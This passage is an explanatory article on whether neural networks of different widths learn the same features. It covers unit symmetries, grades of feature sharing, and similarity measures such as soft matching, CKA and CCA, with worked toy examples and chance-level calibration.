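# Do neural networks of different widths learn the same features, and how can that be tested?

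## What would it mean for two networks to share a feature?

An artificial neural network is a function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as an image into an output such as a label. It works in steps, called layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. This function is often the ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The units between input and output are called hidden units, or neurons, and the number of them in a layer is the layer's width.

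Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A number called the seed fixes the random start and, usually, the order of the examples. A different seed leads to different final weights, but often to almost the same accuracy. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained one image classifier four times from different random starts, and the accuracies all fell between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. These networks might rely internally on the same properties of the images, or on different properties that work equally well. It is harder to tell which when the networks also differ in width, because they then have different numbers of internal values to compare.

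### The activation table

A network small enough to check by hand illustrates the terms. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). Two hidden units are enough. In network A, the hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is their sum. Network B also computes XOR, but its hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is the first value minus twice the second.

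| Input (x₁, x₂) | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | A, output | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | B, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A layer's activations are the values of all its units on an input. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the layer's representation as a table of these activations for many inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. If two networks receive the same inputs, the rows of their tables match up automatically, but the columns do not, and if the widths differ, one table has more columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) frames the comparison this way, with the same n examples for both networks, p₁ units in one and p₂ in the other.

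The word "feature" is much less settled. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on interpretability (the attempt to work out what goes on inside a network), define a feature as a scalar function of the input. They say features correspond to directions, which are weighted sums of a layer's units, and that a single unit is the simplest direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses of the word: a neuron, a direction, a node in a circuit, and a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained on the activations). Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, call every column of the table a feature.

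A single unit often doesn't correspond to a single feature. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They suspect that networks spread features over several units to store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. A feature is therefore better defined broadly, as a property of the input that a network represents internally, whether by one unit, a direction, or a subspace (all the weighted sums of a few directions).

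### Why unit 7 is not unit 7

Swapping the two units of network A, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged for every input. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the algebra for a network W₂σ(W₁x), where σ applies the fixed function to each unit separately. If a matrix P reorders the units, then σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x), so the reordered network W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) equals W₂σ(W₁x). *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! equivalent orderings for a layer of d units, which is two for network A and 3,628,800 for a layer of ten.

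In a ReLU network, one can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number α and divide its outgoing weights by α without changing the output, since ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z). This rescaling fails for functions such as the sigmoid or tanh, whereas reordering works with any activation function. Splitting a unit into two copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's also leaves the output unchanged.

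So a unit's index carries no information, and neither does the size of its activations in a ReLU network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the same point about the index of an attention head, a component of a language model that carries information from earlier words to later ones. Trott argues that even if two models have the same design and the same data, there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in both.

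A network's activation table, like its weights, can change while its output stays fixed. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer networks without ReLUs, where they could describe every optimal solution exactly. For a task that sorts items into a hierarchy, they chose an optimal solution in which the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, draw an elephant. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the argument to ReLU networks, with XOR as one example. Two networks with spare units can give the same output for every possible input and still have nearly uncorrelated tables of similarity between inputs.

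These results concern what is possible. Training favors some of the equivalent solutions over others, and Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, all solutions with the smallest total squared weights have the same pattern of similarity among the inputs, whatever the network's width. How similar trained networks are therefore has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from their having the same outputs or from the existence of the symmetries.

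### Grades of sharing

Whether two networks share features depends on how strict the match must be. For each method of comparison, Klabunde and colleagues record which changes to the table don't affect its result, and this suggests a rough scale from strict to loose.

In the strictest sense, two networks share a feature when they have the same unit, meaning that a column in one table equals a column in the other, apart from scale. If every unit has such a partner, reordering and rescaling the columns makes the tables identical. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) classes this as universality of implementation.

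Under a looser standard, two networks share a feature if a direction in one matches a direction in the other. For example, a single unit in one network can match a weighted sum of several units in the other, with the same value on every input. Networks that share features in this sense each have their own set of meaningful directions, and the two sets correspond.

A still looser criterion is that the two networks share a subspace, but each uses its own axes within it. For example, suppose network C has two hidden units, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and network D has ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

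| Input (x₁, x₂) | C, unit 1 | C, unit 2 | D, unit 1 | D, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No column of C matches a column of D. Across the four inputs, every unit of C has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every unit of D, so no unit has a best partner. Yet C's first unit is exactly (D₁ + D₂ − 1)/2 and its second is (D₂ − D₁ + 1)/2. Anything a later layer can compute from a weighted sum of C's units plus a constant, it can also compute from D's. As points, the rows of D are the rows of C turned anticlockwise by 45 degrees, enlarged and shifted. Correct calculations would therefore show a mediocre match if a researcher paired units and a perfect match if they compared subspaces.

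Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent the varieties of human faces, while another spans the same subspace with five. A one-to-one pairing would then match the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one.

One can also ignore the columns and ask only whether the same inputs are close to each other in both networks. This holds for C and D but not for A and B. In A, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have identical activations, while in B these two are the farthest apart and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have identical activations. This grade is not simply a weaker version of the previous one, because a change that preserves the subspace can alter which inputs are close. Tripling the activations of C's first unit and cutting its outgoing weights to a third leaves the subspace and the output unchanged, but (0, 0), which was equally close to (0, 1) and (1, 0), is now much closer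 to (0, 1).

The loosest grade is producing the same outputs, and it is the only one that A and B meet on the four inputs. Even this agreement depends on the inputs chosen, since at x₁ = x₂ = ½ A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. Klabunde and colleagues warn more generally that two models may agree on a test set because the test set is easy.

A and B do share one direction in their activation tables, the XOR value, because each network outputs it as a weighted sum of its hidden units. Any two networks that agree on their outputs and end in a weighted sum will share at least this direction in their last hidden layer, so it is weak evidence that they reached the answer in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues count "same computational steps" as a separate kind of universality, and an activation table for one layer is not enough to determine whether two networks have it.

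### What "overparameterised" is measured against

Much of the work on width describes its larger networks as overparameterised, which roughly means "larger than necessary", but the standard for what is necessary varies. Duzgun and colleagues note that many authors mean more parameters than data points. In their own comparison, they shrink the width of every layer in a base network by the same factor and call the base overparameterised relative to the shrunken copies. A shrunken copy can still be overparameterised by the first definition. The number of weights between two layers falls with the square of the width, so a half-width copy keeps about a quarter of them, which may still be far more than the number of training examples.

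Other experiments judge overparameterisation against a fixed network, the teacher, which generates the answers that a second network, the student, trains to reproduce. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) calls a student overparameterised if it has more hidden units than the teacher in at least one layer. Theiss and colleagues use no teacher and instead ask whether the same symmetries could turn the network into a narrower one that computes the same function.

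Network A is overparameterised by some of these standards but not others. It has nine parameters, counting biases, for four data points, so it is overparameterised by the first standard. It is also overparameterised by the reference-network standard if the reference is a one-unit network. It is not overparameterised as the student of a two-unit teacher. Nor is it overparameterised by the test of Theiss and colleagues, because no single ReLU unit can produce its function. A finding that "overparameterised networks learn the same features" could therefore be true by one standard and false by another.

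### The universality claim

In 2020, Olah and colleagues made the best-known statement of the idea that features recur across networks. It was the third of three claims, all of which they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. As evidence, which they called anecdotal, they pointed to units that detect curves, and others that detect a change from coarse to fine texture, in four image networks of different design. They also named the main difficulty in getting better evidence: two units can correlate strongly and still be different features. For example, a unit that detects fur texture might correlate strongly with one that detects dog bodies.

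Universality matters a lot to interpretability because finding out what one unit or circuit does can take much manual work, and the result is useful beyond that network only if the same thing turns up in others. If universality holds in a strong form, Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers fill in once and consult for each new model. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it would then make more sense to build automated methods than to study circuits by hand.

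"Analogous" does not specify the grade of sharing. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) criticises the claim for this and proposes a narrower one, with evidence from a toy model and a small language model: networks from different seeds have the same feature directions only after a rotation, as C and D do. If that is right, a label for unit 7 in one network is no use in the next, but a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations) would still work there if one first finds the rotation.

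Researchers still use the claim, though it remains unproven. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, discuss it among the field's core hypotheses. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see a general trend towards similar representations across seeds, widths and designs, but add that nobody fully knows its extent and that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Trott makes the more basic complaint that the field has no coherent theory of when a finding about one model should hold for another. Gurnee and colleagues start with networks that differ only in their random seed, the smallest change they can think of, because they reason that networks with further differences, such as width, are unlikely to be more alike.

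## How can features be compared when the networks have different numbers of units?

One can't subtract a three-column activation table from a six-column one, so researchers either pair the columns under a rule that allows unequal numbers or convert each table into something whose size doesn't depend on the width, such as a list of distances between inputs. This choice determines which grade of sharing a comparison can detect.

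### Pairing units

Researchers usually start pairing units by computing how strongly each unit's activations in one network correlate with each unit's activations in the other over the same inputs. Correlation does not depend on the scale of each unit's activations. Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's value reduces uncertainty about the other's and can detect nonlinear relationships. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs were the same under both measures.

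One-to-one matching pairs each unit in one network with exactly one unit in the other, so that the sum of the correlations between partners is as large as possible. Two layers of N units can be paired in N! ways, but standard algorithms find the best pairing without trying them all. If one layer has three units and the other has six, no such pairing exists, because three units would have no partner.

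Best-partner matching, which Li and colleagues call semi-matching, drops the requirement that partners be unique. Each unit of network X takes the unit of network Y with which it correlates most, and the score is the average of these correlations:

s(X → Y) = (1/Nx) Σᵢ maxⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here Nx is the number of units in X, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i of X and unit j of Y. Several units of X can be matched to the same unit of Y, and some units of Y may not be matched at all. The score is never lower than that of one-to-one matching, because each unit of X is matched to the unit of Y it correlates with most. Rectangular assignment is a compromise that matches every unit of the narrower network to a different unit of the wider one and leaves the wider network's surplus units unmatched.

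*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) uses three networks with 3, 3 and 6 units to show how both rules can mislead. In a version small enough to write out, networks X, Y and Z receive six inputs. Each unit of X responds to a different one of inputs 1, 2 and 3, with the value 1 on that input and 0 on the others. The units of Y do the same for inputs 4, 5 and 6. Z has six units, one for each input. As in the original example, we scale the units to length 1 without subtracting their means, so r is 1 for two identical units and 0 for two that respond to different inputs.

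No unit of X resembles any unit of Y, so their best-partner score is 0. But Z contains an exact copy of every unit in X and every unit in Y, so the scores from X to Z and from Y to Z are both 1. Rectangular assignment gives the same scores. If a score of 1 meant that two networks were the same, X and Y would both be the same as Z, and therefore the same as each other, even though they have no similar units.

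### Soft matching

Khosla and Williams solve this by treating the comparison as a transport problem. Each unit of X is a warehouse that holds 1/Nx of some material, and each unit of Y is a warehouse that needs 1/Ny of it. A plan P lists how much material goes from each unit i to each unit j. No entry can be negative, each row must sum to 1/Nx, and each column must sum to 1/Ny. The soft matching score is the average correlation under the best plan:

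s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

If the two networks have the same width, matching a unit partly to several others never scores higher than the best one-to-one matching, so soft matching reduces to one-to-one matching. Swapping the two networks doesn't change the score. A distance version replaces the correlation with the squared difference between two units' activations, minimises the total and takes the square root.

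For X and Z, each row of the plan sums to 1/3 and each column to 1/6. The plan can therefore move only 1/6 from the first unit of X to its twin in Z, and the remaining 1/6 must go to units of Z with which it has a correlation of 0. The same is true of the other two units, so the score is 3 × 1/6 × 1 + 3 × 1/6 × 0 = 1/2. Y and Z also score 1/2, and X and Y score 0. (With the means subtracted, as in an ordinary correlation, these scores become 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2.) The corresponding distances are 1, 1 and √2. They satisfy the triangle inequality, so the direct distance from X to Y is no longer than the distance through Z.

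A score of 1/2 is a reasonable measure of how similar X and Z are, but it doesn't show that Z contains all the features of X. Best-partner matching is more informative here if it is run in both directions, because it gives 1 from X to Z and 0.5 from Z to X.

Soft matching also depends on how many copies of each unit a wide network contains. Suppose one six-unit network, Even, has two copies of each of X's three units, while another, Uneven, has four copies of the first unit and one copy of each of the others.

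| Network compared with X | Best partner, from X | Best partner, to X | Rectangular assignment | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y (3 unrelated units) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z (X's units and 3 others) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Even (2 + 2 + 2 copies) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uneven (4 + 1 + 1 copies) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Uneven has exactly the same features as X, but it loses a third of the soft matching score because only half the material from each of X's second and third units can go to an identical unit. If a wide network's extra units are mostly duplicates, a low soft matching score might reflect unequal numbers of copies rather than different features.

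All of these rules underestimate how many features two networks share when units mix several features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate the effect for uncorrelated features. If a unit in one network carries a single feature and its best match in the other mixes n features equally, their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. Correlations can also be low when both networks mix features to the same degree but group them differently. If one network's units combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best correlations are 0.5, even though both networks represent the same features.

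Small networks can store the same features but divide them among their units differently. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks from different seeds to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units, then compared how the units in each pair divided up the features that both networks had stored. For almost every unit, the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

When networks differ in depth, we must also decide which layers to compare. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends soft matching to this case by adding a second transport plan, which matches each layer of one network to a weighted combination of the other network's layers.

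### Comparing whole representations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids pairing columns by comparing inputs instead. One subtracts the mean from each column of X and computes XXᵀ, a table with one row and one column for each input. Its entry for two inputs is large when they activate the layer in a similar way. With n inputs this table is n by n, whatever the width, so one can compare it entry by entry with the same table for Y. For linear CKA, the most common version, the result simplifies to

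CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. As *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* points out, the numerator is also the sum of the squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. CKA thus uses all pairs of units, where matching uses only the best ones. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others does not.

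Representational similarity analysis (RSA), an older method from neuroscience, also compares two tables of relations between inputs. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) notes that RSA's definition does not specify how to measure the distance between inputs or which statistic to use to compare the tables, so two studies that both report RSA may have computed different quantities.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for shared directions. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most with each other. Then it finds the next most correlated pair of sums, which must be uncorrelated with the sums already found, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. This gives one correlation for each unit of the narrower layer (if none of its units is redundant). Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational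 similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, obtain all of them at once as the singular values of

Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2)

Σ_X and Σ_Y contain the covariances among the units within each layer, and Σ_XY contains the covariances between the two layers' units. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes. Rotating or stretching either layer doesn't change the canonical correlations as long as no direction is collapsed to zero, so CCA tests whether the layers share a subspace.

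The simplest summary is the mean correlation, but it gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as one that accounts for most of the layer's variance. Morcos and colleagues built artificial pairs of representations with a known shared part and found that the mean underestimated the sharing as they added unshared noise. One remedy, SVCCA, discards the low-variance directions before running CCA. Morcos and colleagues instead propose projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which weights each correlation by how much of one layer's activations its direction accounts for. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the networks can change the score.

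Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of points remain after one has rotated or reflected one of them to fit the other as closely as possible. The usual formula, the minimum of ‖X − YQ‖_F over all rotations and reflections Q, requires tables of equal width. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* objects that one has to bring unequal tables to a common dimension first, and that the definition doesn't say which. Khosla and Williams give an equivalent formula that has no such requirement:

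d(X, Y) = √(‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*)

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. Padding the narrower table with columns of zeros gives the same number. Cutting the wider table down to its main directions generally doesn't, because the result then depends on how many directions one keeps. Researchers usually subtract the column means and scale each table so that its squared entries sum to 1, which puts the distance between 0 and √2.

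Mutual nearest neighbours is the loosest of these measures. For each input i, one lists the k inputs with the most similar activations in each network and computes the share of the list that the networks have in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that this measure compares which inputs are neighbours but not how far apart they are. Two networks could therefore score as more alike without the distances between inputs becoming more similar across the networks.

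### The measures on four small networks

The two-unit networks A, B, C and D are small enough that all of this can be computed by hand. D is C rotated and enlarged, while A and B share only the XOR direction. The table also includes a comparison of C with a copy whose first unit's activations are tripled.

| Measure | What it tests for | Symmetric? | C and D | C and C with one unit tripled | A and B |
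|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-partner matching | same units | no | 0.71 | 1 | 0 from A, −0.17 from B |
| Soft matching | same units | yes | 0.71 | 1 | −0.17 |
| Mean CCA | same subspace | yes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | same geometry of inputs | yes | 1 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is identical) | same geometry of inputs | yes | 0 | 0.46 | 1.29 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | same neighbours | yes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

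Only the two matching scores distinguish C from D. Khosla and Williams make the same point with the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Many of these filters detect edges, but hardly any do after a random rotation. CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance still treat the two versions as equivalent.

Tripling one unit's activations affects only CKA and Procrustes distance. This could be considered a fault, since the network's output need not change. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* defends it on the grounds that networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on their highest-variance directions, so scale carries information that CCA discards. Khosla and Williams similarly argue against ignoring rotations. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which distinguishes the units' own axes from all others, so one should not assume that the choice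 of axes is arbitrary.

For A and B, the two canonical correlations are 1 and 0. The correlation of 1 comes from the XOR value, which CCA finds even though it accounts for only a third of the variance in A and an eleventh in B. CKA is close to 0 because it weights directions by their variance. The neighbour score is 0.5, which is below the two-thirds that unrelated networks would average with so few inputs.

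None of these measures directly tests for shared directions, the grade between shared units and shared subspaces. CCA finds directions that correlate across the networks, but neither network necessarily uses them as separate features. To test for shared directions, researchers first have to extract candidate features from each network, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and then match those features as if they were units. Regression predicts the units of one network from weighted sums of the other's units, so it can detect when a unit in one network corresponds to a direction in the other.

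### Why a wide network can look similar to everything

A wide network gets high scores for different reasons under different measures. In best-partner matching and rectangular assignment, it offers more candidate units, and the score doesn't penalize those left unmatched. This is why Z matched both X and Y.

CCA can give a high score just because the layers are compared on too few inputs. If a layer has at least as many independent units as there are inputs, weighted sums of its units can reproduce any pattern of values over those inputs, so it contains every possible direction. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations then gives the same score for every such layer, whatever it has learned. In the 3-3-6 example, Z has six units and there are six inputs, so CCA gives a score of 1 both for X and Z and for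 Y and Z. It gives a mean of 0.33 for X and Y, because both can distinguish inputs 1 to 3 from inputs 4 to 6. The perfect correlation between A and B was also unavoidable, because with four inputs, any two layers of two independent units share at least one direction after the means are subtracted.

CKA does better on the 3-3-6 example, giving 0.75 for X and Z and 0.11 for X and Y, but it also depends on width. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider two layers that share a fixed part of their signal and are otherwise random and independent. If the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays the same, CKA rises towards 1 regardless of how much signal they share. This happens because, with very many random units, all pairs of different inputs become about equally dissimilar, so both layers have nearly the same table of relations between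 inputs. Among the CCA variants, Gröger and colleagues find that PWCCA approaches its maximum once the width reaches the number of inputs, while SVCCA changes little because it first reduces each layer to a small, fixed number of directions.

Soft matching removes the advantage of having more candidates, but a plan fitted to a few inputs can still match units that correlate only by chance. Longon and colleagues therefore fit the matching on some inputs, score it on others, and report the average over five cross-validation folds. Morcos and colleagues used a cruder method for networks of different widths, always comparing a random subset of 128 filters from the final layer. This makes the tables the same size, but it leaves out most of a wide layer, including any feature that only the omitted filters carry.

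### Disagreements on trained networks

Nobody knows the true similarity between trained networks, so researchers test the measures on cases where they have some reason to expect a particular answer. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* used ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified that layer 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent, and the CCA variants between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent. On Transformers, the design behind current language models, several CCA variants did as well as linear CKA or better, so CCA's failure on the image classifiers does not extend to all networks.

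*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison, covering 24 measures, six tests and 14 network designs for images, language and graphs. No measure did well throughout. CKA ranked first overall for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a little-used measure related to mutual nearest neighbours, ranked first for images.

One of the six tests is closely related to whether networks share features. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial marker to the training data that revealed the correct label, and made it more reliable for some groups of models than for others. They scored each measure on how consistently it rated two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups, with 1 meaning always. For ResNet18, an image classifier, CKA scored 1.00 and best-partner matching 0.97. For the language model BERT, the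 same two measures scored only 0.38 and 0.34, while Jaccard similarity scored 0.64. In another test, the groups differed in how much the researchers had distorted the training images. CKA still scored 0.90 on ResNet18, but best-partner matching fell to 0.45.

The preparation of the tables can matter as much as the choice of measure. The benchmark tests Procrustes distance with and without scaling each table to the same overall size. On the task of separating BERT models trained on correct labels from models trained on partly or wholly random labels, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled version 0.86.

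The models in each of these tests have the same design and differ in their seed or training data, so the rankings don't establish which measure is best for comparing a narrow network with a wide one. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared models of different designs in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*. They grouped 35 image models, all trained on the same dataset, into families by design and training method. For each measure, they subtracted the average similarity between families from the average similarity within families, then divided the result by the typical spread of the scores. RSA separated the families best, at 3.95, followed by CKA at 3.91 and soft matching at 3.59. Linear regression, which allows a much more flexible mapping, separated them less well.

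Wu and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the stricter measures, and it is one if the goal is to recognise a model's family. But measures do better on their test if they are sensitive to design. If two families learn the same features and only arrange them differently across their units, a measure that rates the families as similar is right about the features but still does badly on the test. There is also reason to be careful with CKA, despite its good results here. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* describes earlier work in which researchers changed CKA to arbitrary values while barely changing what the network computed.

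## How much similarity would appear by chance?

Two networks that share nothing still score above 0 on CKA. Two activation tables of 1,000 rows, filled with independent random numbers, have a CKA of about 0.09 when each table has 100 columns and about 0.50 when each has 1,000. A CKA of 0.5 between two wide layers may therefore arise by chance. Interpreting it requires a null baseline, the score a measure gives when the kind of sharing in question is absent.

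### How width raises the score

Over a limited number of inputs, two unrelated units almost always correlate a little. For normally distributed activations, the squared correlation averages 1/(n − 1) over n inputs, so a typical chance correlation over 1,000 inputs is about 0.03, positive or negative. CKA's numerator adds up the squared covariances of every pair of units, and squares can't cancel out. Gröger and colleagues prove that for two independent layers of widths dx and dy, whose units have variance 1 and are uncorrelated within each layer, the expected sum is

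E‖C‖²_F = dx·dy/(n − 1)

where C is the table of covariances between the two layers' units. With 1,000 inputs, two layers of 100 units have 10,000 pairs and an expected sum of about 10. Two layers of 1,000 units have a million pairs and an expected sum of about 1,000.

CKA divides this sum by ‖Sx‖_F‖Sy‖_F, where Sx and Sy contain the covariances within each layer. For normally distributed activations, the expected value of ‖Sx‖²_F is dx(n + dx)/(n − 1), and likewise for y. Putting these expected values into the formula for CKA gives a good approximation of its chance level:

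CKA ≈ √( dx·dy / ((n + dx)(n + dy)) )

(If one doesn't subtract the column means first, each n becomes n + 1, which hardly matters.)

| Widths | Chance CKA, 1,000 inputs | Chance CKA, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 100 and 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

If one 100-unit network were compared with wider and wider networks on 1,000 inputs, CKA would rise from 0.09 towards 0.30 even if the networks had nothing in common. Using more inputs reduces this chance similarity, but the number of inputs has to be large relative to the networks' widths.

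Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show this effect in a simulation. They compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA depended strongly on the number of columns (the formula above gives 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000), while a debiased version correctly showed no similarity. The debiased version leaves out each input's similarity to itself, which is positive in both networks no matter what they have learned.

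The formula assumes that units are uncorrelated, but real units are correlated. For normally distributed activations, the formula still works if each width is replaced with the layer's participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the layer's main axes. The participation ratio is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary. For example, a layer made of 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, each appearing ten times, has 1,000 units but a participation ratio of 100, so its chance level is that of a 100-unit layer.

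The width effect also appears in trained networks. Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of image models within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, on the same 1,024 images. The CKA score needed to beat chance rose with a pair's total width (correlation 0.88).

Recording only a random sample of a wide layer's units to avoid the problem can cause the opposite error. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) examines an estimator of CKA that already corrects for the limited number of inputs. When the estimator uses only some of the units, its value is too low on average, and the shortfall grows with the participation ratio. When that ratio is much larger than the number of sampled units, two perfectly aligned layers can score close to 0.

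The mutual nearest neighbours measure has a simpler baseline. For each input, two unrelated networks share an average of k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours, where n is the number of inputs, whatever the networks' widths. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01.

### Taking the best of many comparisons

Researchers often don't know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. The highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the highest of 2,304 would be 3.5 above it. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so there are fewer independent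 comparisons than pairs, but deeper networks still get a higher best score by chance. They are often wider too, which raises all their scores.

Best-partner matching also selects the highest of many scores, but among units instead of layers. With 1,000 inputs and independent, normally distributed activations, the highest correlation that appears by chance averages about 0.08 among 100 candidates and 0.10 among 1,000. With only 100 inputs, these correlations are about three times as large. Width matters much less here than for CKA. However, the calculation underestimates chance correlations for ReLU units, many of which are zero on most inputs. Two units that happen to be active on the same single input and no others have a correlation of 1.

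### Calibration by shuffling

Real activations rarely fit the assumptions behind such formulas. Gröger and colleagues therefore estimate the chance level from the networks' own activations, with a procedure that works for any measure:

1. Compute the score of the two activation tables as usual.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that the first network's activations for one image are next to the second network's activations for a different image. Compute the score again.
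3. Repeat the shuffle at least 200 times.
4. Sort all the scores, including the original, from lowest to highest. With 200 shuffles and a 5 per cent error rate, the threshold τ is the 191st of the 201 scores.
5. Convert the original score s into a calibrated score, max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

Shuffling a table's rows breaks the link between the two networks' activations for the same input, but leaves the table's width and its units' variances and correlations unchanged. The calibrated score is 0 for any similarity at or below the threshold and 1 for a perfect match. If a narrow pair and a wide pair of networks both have a CKA of 0.60, but their thresholds are 0.09 and 0.50, their calibrated scores are 0.56 and 0.20.

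If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the score for each shuffle must be chosen the same way. This means applying the same shuffle to every layer of the second network, recomputing the scores for all pairs, and recording the highest. Gröger and colleagues tested this on pairs of random "networks" with between 2 and 128 layers. The raw maximum rose with the number of layers, and so did the maximum of scores calibrated separately for each pair of layers. The maximum stayed flat only when they calibrated it directly.

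The 5 per cent error rate holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. If a test set contains ten photographs of each object, for example, the shuffle has to take these groups into account.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Calibration changed the interpretation of a well-known claim about convergence. In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and learn from more varied data, they converge on the same representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. As part of their evidence, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better the language model, the more its nearest neighbours agreed with those of the vision models.

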